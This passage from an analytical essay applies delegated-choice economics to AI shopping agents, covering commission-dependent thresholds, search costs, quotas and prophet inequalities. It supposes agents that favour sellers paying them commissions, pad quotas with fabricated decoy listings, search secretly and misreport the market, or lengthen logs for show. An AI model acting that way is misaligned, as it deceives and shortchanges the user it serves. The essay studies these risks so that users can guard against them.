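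A firm loses almost nothing by refusing the first few good offers. Suppose it accepts everything with v above zero, then starts refusing high-commission offers worth less than a dollar. It loses at most a dollar each time the agent has nothing else. Otherwise it gets an ordinary acceptable offer, which may be worth far more. The benefit grows with the commission, because an agent that has to give up a large commission has more offers to fall back on.

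Armstrong and Vickers draw the same lesson for companies. They argue that a chief executive generally shouldn't approve every project that returns more than the cost of capital. A 1995 study by Poterba and Summers found that American firms required considerably more than that. Guo and Shmaya (2023) suggest in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* that a related model may help explain why.

The threshold also becomes stricter when the agent has more offers. In the Poisson case, increasing m raises r(u) at every commission above zero. As m grows very large, the user accepts only offers close to the best possible, and as m approaches zero, the user accepts any good offer.

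For other distributions, Armstrong and Vickers need a regularity condition, and they give an example in which the result fails. Suppose the agent usually has no offers but occasionally has exactly two. The user should set the threshold as if there were always two, since the threshold has no effect when there are none. If one more offer always turns up, the agent nearly always has exactly one offer and occasionally has three, so the user should accept almost anything good. The best threshold therefore depends on how often the agent has more than one offer when it has any.

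### Five rules compared

Armstrong and Vickers solve a simple case in full. The user's gain v is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the commission u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the two are independent, and the number of offers is Poisson with mean m. At a threshold of r, a share (1 − r)/2 of offers clear it, and they clear it by (1 − r)/2 on average. The equation becomes r′ = m(1 − r)²/4, and its solution is

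r(u) = mu/(4 + mu).

If one unit is worth $100 per laptop, offers range from $100 worse than not buying to $100 better. The thresholds are then as follows.

| Commission | Threshold with 4 offers on average | Threshold with 10 offers on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Higher than on a quarter of offers | $20 | $38 |
| Median | $33 | $56 |
| Highest | $50 | $71 |

The table's first column gives ranks rather than dollars because only the order of the commissions matters when u and v are independent and the user cares only about v. A seller who pays the agent $500 needs no higher threshold than one who pays $50 if each is the top payer in its market.

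On average, the agent holds mu offers with commissions below u. A user who faced only those offers and set the best rule for them would expect to gain mu/(4 + mu), which is the threshold at u. Setting u = 1 gives the user's expected gain from the whole rule, m/(4 + m).

The next table compares that gain with the results of four other policies. Its figures are calculated from the same assumptions and are in units of $100.

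| Policy | Expected gain, m = 4 | Expected gain, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | 0 | 0 |
| Accept every offer with v above zero | 0.432 | 0.497 |
| Best flat threshold | 0.491 | 0.694 |
| Best rule, r(u) = mu/(4 + mu) | 0.500 | 0.714 |
| First-best | 0.568 | 0.801 |

A user who accepts any offer gains nothing on average, however many offers there are, because the agent picks by commission and the average v is zero. A user who accepts every good offer gains 0.5 on average from each purchase, and the agent has at least one good offer with probability 1 − e^(−m/2). Extra offers make a purchase more likely but don't raise the average gain from it, so this policy can never yield more than 0.5 on average.

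Most of the benefit of being strict comes from setting one higher threshold for all commissions. With ten offers on average, moving from "anything good" to the best flat threshold adds 0.197, and letting the threshold rise with the commission adds only another 0.021.

Even under the best rule, with four offers on average, the user buys 75% of the time, compared with 86% for someone who can see every offer. In about one search in nine, therefore, the user buys nothing even though the agent had an offer worth buying.

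The best rule is quite different if the user gets the commissions back through a lower fee, so that u counts in full. The slope then becomes m(1 − r)²/4 − 1. With four offers on average, the slope is zero from the start, so the user should accept every offer with v above zero, whatever the commission. With fewer offers, the threshold falls as u rises, and the user should accept some high-commission offers that would be slightly bad without the commission.

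### When the user can't see the commission

In the 2009 version of their paper, Armstrong and Vickers consider a principal who can't observe the agent's payoff, so the rule can depend only on v, the principal's payoff.

If u and v are independent, the best such rule is a flat threshold, for much the same reason that the best rule at each commission is a threshold. The agent's choice among permitted offers has nothing to do with v, so the user only has to decide what share of offers to accept, and should accept the best ones. With a flat threshold t in the uniform example, the expected gain is

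(1 + t)/2 × (1 − e^(−m(1 − t)/2)).

Raising t increases the average gain from a purchase but reduces the chance of making one. The best t is about 0.35 with four offers on average and 0.56 with ten (arithmetic).

A flat threshold is too strict with low-commission offers and too lenient with high-commission ones. With either four or ten offers, it matches the best rule just above the median commission. The user loses only about 2% of the gain with four offers and 3% with ten. Knowing every commission would be worth $0.90 per laptop in the first case and about $2 in the second. A firm that had to pay for this information, or spend staff time on it, might well do without it. These are average losses in one example. Kleinberg and Kleinberg study how badly a flat threshold can do in the worst case.

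### When the commission is related to quality

An agent's ranking may be related to what the user wants, although it is convenient to assume the two are independent. Models in the ACES shopping experiment preferred products with higher ratings, which probably helps the user. A percentage commission rewards an agent for choosing the most expensive of several identical laptops, which hurts the user. If products are placed on a page at random, a preference for certain positions is unrelated to quality.

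Armstrong and Vickers compare such cases in an example with two offers on average. They assume v follows an exponential distribution, so it is never negative, and many gains are small while a few are large. When commission and quality are unrelated, v averages 1 at every commission. When the relationship is at its most positive, the average rises from 0.25 at no commission to 1.75 at the highest, and when it is at its most negative, the average falls from 1.75 to 0.25. They plot the results, and the figures here are calculated from a numerical solution of their equation.

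| Relation between commission and quality | Threshold at the median commission | Threshold at the highest commission | Highest-commission offers that clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.46 | 1.22 | 50% |
| None | 0.69 | 1.10 | 33% |
| Negative | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1% |

The user accepts more offers when the relation between commission and v is positive. At the median commission, where v has the same distribution in all three cases, this is entirely because the threshold is lower. The agent's fallbacks all have smaller commissions, so in the positive case they tend to be poor, and the user gains less by refusing a decent offer. At the highest commission, the thresholds are nearly the same and slightly higher in the positive case, but more offers are good enough to clear them. So a user who learns that the agent's favourite sellers are usually good should expect to accept more of their offers,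 but shouldn't necessarily demand less of them.

When commissions are hidden, a flat threshold can also stop being the best rule if u and v are related. In the earlier example, the firm refuses laptop offer A, worth 10 to it and 9 to the agent, in the hope of getting offer B, worth 100 to it and 7 to the agent. Suppose there is also an offer C that is always available and is worth 6 to the firm and 1 to the agent. A flat threshold above 10 still gives the firm 70 on average. To accept C, a flat threshold must be 6 or less, which also lets the agent propose A. But if the firm refuses offers worth 10 and accepts those worth 6 or 100, the agent proposes B when it exists and C otherwise, which gives the firm an average of 70 + 0.3 × 6 = 71.8.

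Refusing a gain of 10 while accepting a gain of 6 makes sense only in light of the commissions. A firm that could see them would set a higher threshold for offers with a commission of 9. Without seeing them, it could adopt this rule only if it knew which values of v tend to come with large commissions. That seems hard to know about payments it can't observe, and a mistake could lead it to permit A again.

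### A ban or a higher standard

A user who knows which seller the agent favours, but not how much that seller pays, can set a separate threshold for that seller. Similarly, in merger control, Nocke and Whinston (2013), cited by Guo and Shmaya, find that an authority should apply a tougher standard to mergers that involve larger partners.

Suppose the agent proposes the favoured seller's offer whenever the firm would accept it, and the firm expects to gain 0.5 from whatever the agent would otherwise bring from other sellers. The favoured seller's v is again equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The favoured seller's threshold should be 0.5, by the indifference condition. These are the firm's expected gains under four rules for that seller (arithmetic).

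| Rule for the favoured seller | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Accept anything | 0 |
| Accept every offer with v above zero | 0.5 |
| Ban the seller | 0.5 |
| Accept only if v is at least 0.5 | 0.5625 |

The higher standard is better than a ban because a quarter of the seller's offers meet it, and those offers are worth 0.25 more than the fallback on average. If the firm can measure v correctly and at no cost, a ban can never do better than the right threshold, since a ban is a threshold that no offer can meet. The two are equivalent if the seller never offers anything better than the fallback, so the laptop firm can treat A, which is always worth 10, as banned.

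A ban can be the better choice when the firm measures v badly. Suppose the favoured seller's offers look better than they are by an amount d, perhaps because the seller leaves out delivery charges or the agent describes the seller's laptops too favourably. A firm that applies its threshold of 0.5 to the inflated figure accepts offers whose true v is as low as 0.5 − d. Compared with a ban, it gains (0.25 − d²)/4, which is positive when d is below 0.5 and negative when d is above 0.5. With one unit equal to $100, the firm should keep the seller if its offers look up to $50 better than they are, and ban it if the exaggeration is larger. If the firm knows d, it can raise the threshold by d and again do better than a ban.

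Checking the favoured seller's offers may also cost too much. In the same example, the firm has to check them only when the agent proposes one, which happens a quarter of the time. Each proposed offer from this seller is worth $25 more than the fallback on average, so the firm should ban the seller if checking its offers costs over $25 more per laptop than checking anyone else's.

In the extreme case, the user can't measure v at all. In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) study a principal who can only permit or ban each option in advance. The agent's gain from an option is v plus a fixed bias. The principal knows the bias but not v, and so can ban a favoured option but can't hold it to a higher standard. They show that if the options' values are independent of one another, a simple policy of banning every option whose bias exceeds some cut-off can secure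 at least a third of what the best possible list of permitted options would.

### What if the user can't measure v?

In an example from Khodabakhsh and colleagues, the user's expected payoff depends heavily on being able to check offers. Each of n sellers has an offer worth almost 1 to the user with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing, and the agent ranks the sellers in a fixed order, whatever their offers are worth. With ten sellers, a user who can only ban sellers gets the offer of the highest-ranked permitted seller, which is worth about 0.1 on average. A user who sees every offer expects about 0.65. A user who sees only the proposed offer, but can tell whether it is worthless and refuse it, also expects about 0.65 (by arithmetic). The agent's bias does no harm in that case, because all the offers that pass are equally good.

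Hajiaghayi and Shin note that checking may be impractical when it is expensive or the transaction is a one-off. A firm buying a laptop can read its price and memory from the listing and work out most of v, but the chance of a hardware fault in the second year is much harder to judge. This doesn't undermine the rule if the agent can't judge this risk any better. If the agent knows more, it can use that knowledge to choose among offers that look equally good to the user. That does little damage if the hidden differences are unrelated to u. It does more damage if sellers of unreliable laptops can afford larger commissions because they spend less on parts.

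### What if the user doesn't know which offers to expect?

The best threshold depends on how many offers the agent is likely to hold, which the user can only guess. In the uniform example, a wrong guess does little harm. A firm that sets its rule for an average of ten offers when the average is really four expects 0.470 instead of 0.500. A firm that sets its rule for four when the average is really ten expects 0.676 instead of 0.714. Each loses 5 or 6%, much less than it would lose by accepting every good offer.

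The firm has a more serious problem if it doesn't know how valuable the offers might be. Hajiaghayi and Shin point out that, with a single agent, no rule chosen without knowledge of the distribution can guarantee any fixed fraction of the first-best. The laptop example shows why this holds for a simple permitted set. If the firm accepts A, it gets 10 even when the agent also holds a B worth a million. If it refuses A, it gets nothing when A is the only offer. The firm can't choose between these risks without some idea of how likely B is and how much it might be worth.

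A user with no such idea can still aim to limit regret, the difference between the gains from the best available offer and the chosen one. Guo and Shmaya find the rule that minimises the largest possible regret. When the agent can propose only one offer, the user accepts it for certain if v is high enough, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that falls as u rises. Like the Armstrong and Vickers rule, this rule is stricter on offers that the agent likes more, but it replaces some refusals with a chance of acceptance.

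Accepting at random can help even when the user knows the distribution. In *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, the principal accepts A half the time. The agent then expects 4.5 from proposing A and 7 from proposing B, so it still proposes B when it can, and the principal expects 71.5 instead of 70. A firm using this rule would have to convince the agent that it really will decide at random. Armstrong and Vickers leave random rules out of their main analysis partly because they find it hard to imagine anyone committing to one.

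A principal can also learn the distribution from experience. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe work in which a principal does this by delegating repeatedly, even to an agent that looks ahead and may try to influence what the principal learns. A shopping firm could at first accept every offer the agent proposes. If u and v are unrelated, these offers are a fair sample of v, because the agent didn't select them for v. But the firm can't tell from them how many other offers the agent held.

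The assumption that offers are independent draws can also fail. If memory prices jump, every laptop becomes a worse buy at once, and a firm with a fixed $50 threshold may refuse all of them for months. The firm can avoid this by tying the threshold to something it can observe without relying on the agent, such as a published price index.

### What if the agent's ranking changes?

A threshold that varies with u is only as good as the user's information about u. Since few users see commissions, they would usually have to infer the ranking by testing the agent, and an operator can change the ranking overnight. Suppose the firm sets its thresholds by last spring's ranking, and today's ranking is completely unrelated to it. In the uniform example, the firm expects 0.479 with an average of four offers and 0.657 with an average of ten (arithmetic). Both figures are below the 0.491 and 0.694 that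 the best flat threshold would give, because the firm is strict with the wrong sellers.

With ten offers, the varying threshold gains 0.021 over a flat one if the ranking is current and loses 0.037 if it is out of date, so the firm should use the varying threshold only if it is at least 64% sure that the ranking still holds. With four offers, the figure is 56%. When u and v are unrelated, the firm can set a flat threshold without knowing the ranking, so changes in who pays the agent don't affect that threshold.

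The model also treats u as a fixed property of each offer. In the ABxLab experiments, however, how much GPT-5 favoured an offer also depended on the other offer. A best-seller sentence had a much larger effect when the two products had the same price and rating. This matters less for a strict user, because a high threshold leaves the agent only offers that are good for the user, and a seller's sentence that changes the choice between two of those does little harm.

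Some agents have no ranking of sellers. The assistants in Magentic Marketplace mostly took whichever proposal arrived first, so the same restaurant could be their first choice in one run and their last in the next. Unless the user can see the order in which proposals arrived, they have nothing to base a varying threshold on and must use the same threshold for every offer.

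## Which offers to permit when the agent stops searching too early

An agent that stops early may hold only one offer. Whether refusing that offer helps the user depends on why the agent stopped.

In the laptop example, suppose offer A, worth 10 to the firm, is at the top of the first page, and the agent has to look further to learn whether B, worth 100, exists. If the firm refuses A, the result depends on the kind of agent.

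- *Looking costs the agent something.* The agent gains 7 from B, which exists with probability 0.7, so it expects 4.9 from looking. If looking costs it more than that, it returns with nothing, and the firm would have done better to accept A.
- *The agent takes the first acceptable offer but resumes after a refusal.* It keeps looking and finds B whenever B exists.
- *The agent quits after a fixed number of looks.* If it looks only once, it never gets as far as B, and the firm gets 0 instead of 10.

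A *look* here means examining one more offer.

### When looking costs the agent something

In the 2008 version of their paper, Armstrong and Vickers also study an agent that examines offers one at a time. In the simplest case, examining each offer costs the agent C, which could be the operator's computing bill. The user pays none of this cost, and neither side minds waiting.

The agent searches until it finds a permitted offer that gives it at least U, its *reservation gain*. U is what the agent expects to gain from continuing to search, after subtracting the cost of that search. If U is negative, the agent doesn't search.

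The user wants the highest possible expected gain, Z, but has to leave the agent willing to look. Let g be the amount of v that the user should be willing to give up to raise the agent's expected gain by one unit. (Formally, g is the Lagrange multiplier on the agent's incentive to search.) If the user permits an offer (v, u), the search ends when the agent finds it. That outcome is worth v + gu, counting the user's gain and the encouragement to the agent. If the user refuses, the search continues, which is worth Z + gU on the same scale. The user should therefore permit the offer if v + gu is at least Z + gU, which gives the threshold

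r(u) = Z − g(u − U).

This is a straight line for any distribution of offers. When waiting is free, it must also slope down. Z is then the average v of the offers the user buys. If the line were flat or rising, every purchase would be worth at least Z and most would be worth more, so their average couldn't be Z. Some purchases must therefore be worth less than Z, and these should be offers with high commissions, because permitting them does the most to keep the agent searching.

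In the uniform example, v ranges from −1 to 1 and u from 0 to 1. The user does best to leave the agent no more than it needs, so U = 0 and the rule is r(u) = Z − gu. Two conditions determine Z and g.

1. The agent breaks even on each look. A share (1 − Z + gu)/2 of the offers with commission u clear the threshold. Averaging u times that share over all commissions gives (1 − Z)/4 + g/6, which must equal C.
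2. Purchases are worth Z on average. This works out as g = √3(1 − Z).

Together they give

r(u) = 1 − (2C/κ)(1 + √3u), where κ = 1/2 + 1/√3, or about 1.08.

The next table shows this rule and the best flat threshold at two search costs. C = 0.1 means that each look costs the agent a tenth of the highest commission. The best flat threshold is 1 − 4C, because a higher one would make looking unprofitable for the agent. Except for the formula for r(u), these figures are arithmetic from the same assumptions.

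| | C = 0.1 | C = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sloping rule: threshold with no commission | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Sloping rule: threshold at the highest commission | 0.49 | −0.52 |
| Sloping rule: user's expected gain | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Sloping rule: average number of looks | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Best flat threshold | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Flat threshold: user's expected gain | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Flat threshold: average number of looks | 5.0 | 1.7 |

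The sloping rule gives the agent an average commission of 0.58 per purchase instead of 0.5. The increase covers the cost of a few more looks, which benefit the user slightly. When looks cost little, the slope hardly matters. At C = 0.01, the threshold falls only from 0.98 to 0.95.

At C = 0.3, about 14% of purchases under the sloping rule are worse for the user than not buying. A user who refused all such offers would end up with nothing, because the agent wouldn't search. Half of all offers have v above zero, and their average commission is 0.5, so the agent would expect to earn 0.25 from a look that costs it 0.3.

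Setting the threshold too high can hurt the user much more than setting it too low. With a flat threshold of 0.60, the agent is only just willing to search when its search cost, C, is 0.1. If C is actually 0.11, the agent gives up and the user gets zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 reduces the user's average payoff by only 0.05 and keeps the agent searching until C exceeds 0.125. A user who is unsure of C should therefore set a lower threshold than their best estimate of C would allow.

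### Delay, returned commissions and safe defaults

Armstrong and Vickers also let the agent choose how fast to search, where faster search takes more effort, and assume that both sides prefer to buy sooner. The best rule is still a straight line. In the limit where both are extremely impatient, the line starts at zero and slopes down, so the user accepts every good offer and some bad ones. In the uniform example with a quadratic cost of effort, that line is r(u) = −0.62u. When both are very patient, the line can slope up.

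A user who gets the commissions back through a lower fee can permit more offers. At C = 0.1, this user's threshold falls from 0.64 to 0.02 as the commission rises. The agent's U is now 0.28, so it passes over offers with commissions below 0.28. Armstrong and Vickers suggest approximating this rule by accepting an offer if v + u exceeds a fixed amount, which is higher when each look costs less.

Besides accepting worse offers, the principal can encourage effort by forbidding some choices. Armstrong and Vickers describe a 2005 model by Szalay in which the agent wants the same outcome as the principal but must make an effort to learn which choice is right. The principal may gain by forbidding moderate choices, since an agent that can't play safe has more reason to find out. Banning laptop A works in a similar way, because the agent can propose A without searching. The ban works only if searching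 for B costs the agent less than 4.9.

### Why the slope is reversed, and what to do about both problems

The threshold rises with the commission for an agent that already holds several offers, because a higher commission can displace more of them. An agent that searches one offer at a time has no other offers in hand. If the user refuses an offer, the agent starts searching again, and what the user can expect from the new search doesn't depend on the commission just turned down. So there is no reason for the threshold to rise, and it falls because the prospect of a high commission gives the agent a reason to search.

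Armstrong and Vickers treat these as separate models, but a real agent could have both faults. It might pay for every look, collect several offers and then pick the seller that pays it the most. The first fault calls for a falling rule and the second for a rising one, and using the wrong rule can leave the user worse off. The rising rule for an agent with ten offers on average, r(u) = 10u/(4 + 10u), leaves a searching agent with an expected commission of just under 0.1 per look, so at C = 0.1 it doesn't search. The best flat threshold for the same ten offers, 0.56, leaves it 0.11, so it does. A user who applies the falling rule for C = 0.1 to an agent that already holds ten offers on average expects 0.65, compared with 0.69 from the best flat threshold (arithmetic).

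A flat threshold therefore seems the sensible choice for a user who suspects both problems. In the uniform example, the loss is 2 to 3% when the agent already holds its offers and 2% when each look costs the agent 0.1. The loss reaches about 10% at C = 0.3, but the user does not need to know any commissions. The threshold should be no higher than an agent with search costs will tolerate.

### When the agent resumes after a refusal

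Now suppose that the effort of searching doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. It proposes the first offer that meets the user's standard and searches again if the user refuses. The assistants in Magentic Marketplace, which mostly took the first proposal they received, might behave like this if a user could refuse their choices.

The user now bears the cost of looking, c, in usage charges or delay. The question is when another look is worth paying for, which is the standard search problem that economists have studied since McCall (1970). Ulbricht (2016), in *Optimal delegated search with adverse selection and moral hazard*, gives its solution. The best threshold z satisfies

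E[max(v − z, 0)] = c.

The left side is the expected improvement from one more look when the offer in hand is worth z. Another look is worthwhile if and only if the offer in hand is worth less than z.

The figures in this part and the next are arithmetic from that theory. For v uniform between −1 and 1, an offer clears z with probability (1 − z)/2 and beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. So (1 − z)²/4 = c, and

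z = 1 − 2√c.

If one unit is $100 and a look costs the user $1, then c = 0.01 and z = 0.8. The user accepts a laptop only if it is worth at least $80 more to them than not buying. One offer in ten passes, so the search takes ten looks on average and costs $10. Purchases are worth $90 on average, which leaves the user with $80, the same as the threshold.

The best way to search is to take the first offer above z. An agent that takes the first permitted offer does this when the user permits only offers above z, so the user could do no better by searching in person. The threshold alone determines when the agent stops, so the user doesn't need to know u or count the looks.

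Setting the threshold somewhat too low or too high reduces the payoff only slightly. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 each yield 0.75 instead of 0.80. A threshold of zero yields 0.48, and one of 0.98 yields slightly less than zero because the search takes a hundred looks.

This result depends on the order of the offers. If a site lists its worst acceptable offers first, the first offer above z will tend to be barely above it. If the site fills the early pages with offers below z, the user pays for the agent to look at more of them.

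The agent must also take the first acceptable offer it finds. Suppose it earns commissions and a look costs it only 0.01. Under a flat threshold of 0.8, it will pass over acceptable offers until it finds one with a commission above 0.55. The search then takes about 22 looks instead of ten, and the user's gain falls to 0.68. The agent searches longer than is good for the user because it is looking for a higher commission, and the user never sees the laptops it skipped.

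### When the agent quits after a fixed number of looks

Some agents may have a budget of steps and stop when they reach it, whatever they have found. Suppose the agent makes up to k looks, proposes the first offer that meets the threshold, and returns with nothing if none does. If looks are free for the user, a threshold t in the uniform example yields

q(1 − q^k), where q = (1 + t)/2.

Here q is both the average value of a purchase and the probability that a single offer fails. This expression is largest when q = (k + 1)^(−1/k), which makes the best threshold 2q − 1. This threshold is 0 for an agent that looks once, 0.26 for three looks and 0.57 for ten.

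The same formula applies to an agent that holds k offers and proposes its favourite, as long as u is unrelated to v. In both cases the user gets one of the acceptable offers, and how the agent chose it is unrelated to its quality. So a user who knows k can set a flat threshold without knowing which kind of agent this is. Kleinberg and Kleinberg reach a similar conclusion from a more general model. They argue that knowing how many options the agent considered may matter more than knowing how much it gains from the one it proposes. They leave open what happens when the agent pays for each draw instead of having a fixed number.

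The next table shows what the user expects from five flat thresholds. In the last column, the agent keeps looking until the user accepts, and each look costs the user 0.01. In the other columns, looks are free.

| Threshold | Looks once | Looks up to 3 times | Looks up to 10 times | Looks until the user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
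| 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.80 is ideal for an agent that resumes searching. If the agent looks only once, though, its single offer passes one time in ten and is then worth 0.9 on average, so the user expects 0.09 instead of the 0.25 from accepting anything good. The opposite mistake, accepting anything good from an agent that would have kept looking, gives up 0.32. A user who doesn't know which column applies could choose 0.40, which yields at least 83% of the best flat threshold's gain in every column.

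A user who can see how many looks remain can do a little better by lowering the threshold as they run out. With three looks, the best thresholds are 0.39 for the first offer, 0.25 for the second and 0 for the last. This schedule yields 0.48, compared with 0.47 for a flat threshold. With ten looks, the best schedule yields 0.74, compared with 0.72 for a flat threshold. These gains could disappear if the agent favours a seller, because the agent can hold back that seller's offer until the threshold drops.

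### Requiring a minimum number of quotes

An obvious remedy for an agent that searches too little is to require it to search more. Bajoori and Wirtz (2022) note in *Optimal delegated search with learning and no monetary transfers* that procurement rules commonly require a minimum number of offers for expensive purchases. One purpose is to make it harder for staff to collude with a particular supplier.

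A quota is an inefficient way to control search because the agent must keep looking even after it finds an excellent offer. Suppose each look reduces the user's payoff by 0.01. If the agent must look at a fixed number of offers and bring back the best, the best quota is 13, which gives a calculated average payoff of 0.73. If the agent instead accepts the first offer worth at least 0.8, the calculated average payoff is 0.80, and the search takes ten looks on average.

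Bajoori and Wirtz agree that a threshold is the more efficient way to make an agent search, but they find another use for the quota. They consider a procurement officer on a fixed salary who knows what prices to expect and wants to search as little as possible. The buyer wants a low price cap in a cheap market and a higher one in an expensive market. But the officer has an incentive to claim that the market is expensive, because the higher cap is easier to meet. A quota can make that claim less attractive to the officer.

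In their numerical example, a look costs the buyer 2. The market is cheap with probability 2/3.

| | Cheap market | Expensive market |
|---|---|---|
| Possible prices | 5, 10 or 20, equally likely | 20 (10%), 40 (10%) or 60 (80%) |
| Value of the item to the buyer | 25 | 100 |
| Best price cap if the buyer knows the market | 10 | 20 |

The buyer lets the officer choose between two rules, a cap of 10 with no quota or a cap of 20 with a quota of at least two offers. In a cheap market, the officer expects 1.5 looks under the first rule and needs two under the second, so the officer chooses the cap of 10. In an expensive market, no offer meets the cap of 10, so the officer chooses the cap of 20. The buyer expects 29.6, almost as much as the 29.67 the buyer would expect if they knew the market.

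A buyer can also use a single rule and raise the cap as the search continues, since each failure makes it more likely that the market is expensive. Bajoori and Wirtz calculate that the best such rule yields 28.3, with a cap of 10 on the first look and 20 afterwards. But they assume here that the buyer can't return to an earlier offer, while in their calculation for the choice of rules the buyer can. If the buyer can return in both cases, the best single rule keeps the cap at 10 for two looks and yields 29.2 (arithmetic). The advantage of offering a choice is then about 0.4 instead of 1.3.

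That advantage also depends on the officer choosing a rule before starting to search. Bajoori and Wirtz point out that an officer who can search in secret will first try for a price under the low cap and, only if that fails, claim that the market is expensive. The buyer is then worse off than with the best single rule. An AI agent could easily do this, because it may be able to search for a few minutes before answering a question about the state of the market.

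### Decoys

An agent can meet a quota without searching properly. If it has found one laptop it wants to propose, it can add two overpriced ones from the same page and truthfully report three quotes. Bajoori and Wirtz recognise this problem and assume that the buyer can verify the number of offers, or that fake ones are costly to produce. An AI agent, however, can produce another listing at almost no cost.

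Armstrong and Vickers describe the same trick in merger control, where a firm with one merger in mind could construct a second that is slightly worse for both consumers and itself. They note that the trick never helps the firm when the principal announces a permitted set. With such a set, the user judges each offer on its own, so a decoy the user won't buy doesn't make them more likely to accept the offer the agent wants to sell.

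A user who still wants a quota could count only offers that meet the threshold. This makes decoys harder to find, but it also makes the search much longer. In the uniform example with a threshold of 0.8, finding three acceptable offers takes 30 looks on average instead of ten.

### Search logs, waiting periods and deadlines

A search log is more useful than a quota if the software that runs the agent's searches records it, rather than the agent itself. The user can then see how many offers the agent examined, estimate k and use that estimate to set the threshold. The log also shows whether the agent contacted new sellers after a refusal. It can't show whether the agent considered an offer seriously, and an agent that has to produce a long log may open pages just to lengthen it. Ulbricht argues that search is generally hard to verify because records of it are soft and easy to manipulate.

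A waiting period forbids the agent to propose any offer before a set time. It makes sense when offers arrive on their own, such as when sellers reply to messages. It doesn't help if the agent sits idle until the period ends, or if it collects five replies and still picks the oldest. If the agent instead picks the seller it favours, favouritism has replaced early stopping as the problem. That may be an improvement, because a threshold works better when the agent has other offers to fall back on.

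A deadline limits how long the user waits, but it doesn't by itself make an agent search harder. Armstrong and Vickers leave open whether a principal who can't pay the agent gains from setting a deadline. Deadlines have a clearer role when the principal can tie payments to them.

### What payment adds

If the user can verify every look, the simplest contract pays the agent its cost for each one. Ulbricht shows that this leads to efficient search even if only the agent knows what the market is like. The agent breaks even however long it searches, so it has no reason to stop early or to lie about the market. Bajoori and Wirtz object that the payment has to be exactly right. If it's slightly too low, the agent still stops as soon as it can, and if it's slightly too high, the agent never wants to stop and has a reason to make good offers look bad.

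If the user can't verify looks but knows the market, a bonus paid only when the agent delivers an offer above the target works as well. In the uniform example, suppose each look costs the agent $1 and the target is $80. One look in ten finds an offer above the target, so a $10 bonus just covers the expected cost of finding one. The user gets a laptop worth $90 on average and keeps $80 after the bonus, as much as from searching in person at the same cost.

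Ulbricht shows that search almost always stops too early when the user can neither observe it nor judge the market. The user's best option is to offer a choice of contracts, each with its own target and a fixed bonus for reaching it. A larger reward for exceeding the target would only make an agent in a good market more tempted to choose an easy target.

Lewis (2012), in *A theory of delegated search for the best alternative*, finds that the best contract sets performance deadlines and pays bonuses for finishing early. In *The When and How of Delegated Search*, the agent gets a fixed fee per period and a bonus for finding a suitable option. The bonus shrinks over time, and the range of suitable options widens. A user who can't pay the agent can copy only the widening range, by lowering the standard as the search goes on.

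An agent paid for results can still stop searching too early if it receives only a small part of the benefit from searching longer. Ulbricht cites Levitt and Syverson (2008), who found that estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than homes they sold for clients and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

### Does an AI agent's effort respond to incentives?

In the model where search is costly, the agent searches more when the rule lets it earn more. This may not be true of an AI agent, because how long it searches could depend mainly on its training, instructions and step budget. If the agent never weighs its operator's commission against the computing bill, the user can't make it search longer by accepting high-commission offers.

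The operator pays for the search, and it may set a larger step budget if it earns more per purchase. But it would probably set one budget for many users, based on average earnings, so a single user's rule would have almost no effect on it. For that user, the agent makes k looks whatever the rule, and being lenient with high-commission sellers only leads to worse purchases. If the agent makes up to ten looks, a user who applies the sloping rule for C = 0.3 expects 0.44, compared with 0.72 from a flat threshold of 0.57 (arithmetic). A large corporate buyer, or a platform that sets one rule for all its customers, has more reason to consider what the operator earns.

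An operator that charges for usage could have the opposite incentive, because each extra search step brings in revenue. If the charge exceeds its costs, the operator is like the overpaid agent that Bajoori and Wirtz describe, which never wants to stop. Its users should then be more concerned about a large bill than about early stopping.

A user with access to search logs can tell which case applies by running similar purchases at different thresholds. In the uniform example, an agent that resumes after refusals makes two looks on average at a threshold of 0 and ten at 0.8. An agent with a fixed budget never makes more than k looks, and it fails to find an acceptable offer more often as the threshold rises. If the agent's effort responds to its earnings, the number of looks should rise at first and then drop to zero once the threshold makes looking unprofitable.

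## How much a simple minimum standard can guarantee

In the uniform example, the best flat threshold gave the user about 86% of the first-best when the agent already held its offers. That figure is for one distribution and an agent whose ranking is unrelated to v. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that, with a flat threshold, the user can guarantee half of the first-best whatever the distribution and however biased the agent.

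The guarantee limits the harm from seller favouritism but not from early stopping, because the first-best counts only the offers that the agent found. If the agent looks at only two of the ten laptops on sale, the user is guaranteed on average at least half the value of the better of those two.

### The gambler and the prophet

The proof comes from a problem about gambling. A gambler knows the distribution of each of a series of random prizes in advance, but sees the prizes one at a time. On seeing each prize, the gambler must either take it and stop or give it up for good. A "prophet" sees all the prizes beforehand and takes the largest. By the *prophet inequality*, the gambler can get at least half as much as the prophet on average. *Matroid Prophet Inequalities* (Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2012) credits this result to Krengel, Sucheston and Garling.

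No rule can guarantee the gambler more than half of the prophet's expected prize. Suppose the first prize is always $10, and the second is $1,000 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. The gambler expects $10 whether they take the first prize or wait for the second. The prophet expects 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 10 = $19.90. As the second prize becomes rarer and proportionally larger, the gambler's share approaches half.

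### From the agent's ranking to the gambler's prizes

Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a user with a permitted set is in the gambler's position.

1. Line up all the offers the agent found, from the one it likes most to the one it likes least.
2. The agent proposes its favourite permitted offer, which is the first permitted offer in the line.
3. A gambler who walks along the same line and takes the first permitted prize ends up with the same offer.
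4. So the user's expected gain from a permitted set equals the gambler's expected prize from the matching rule.

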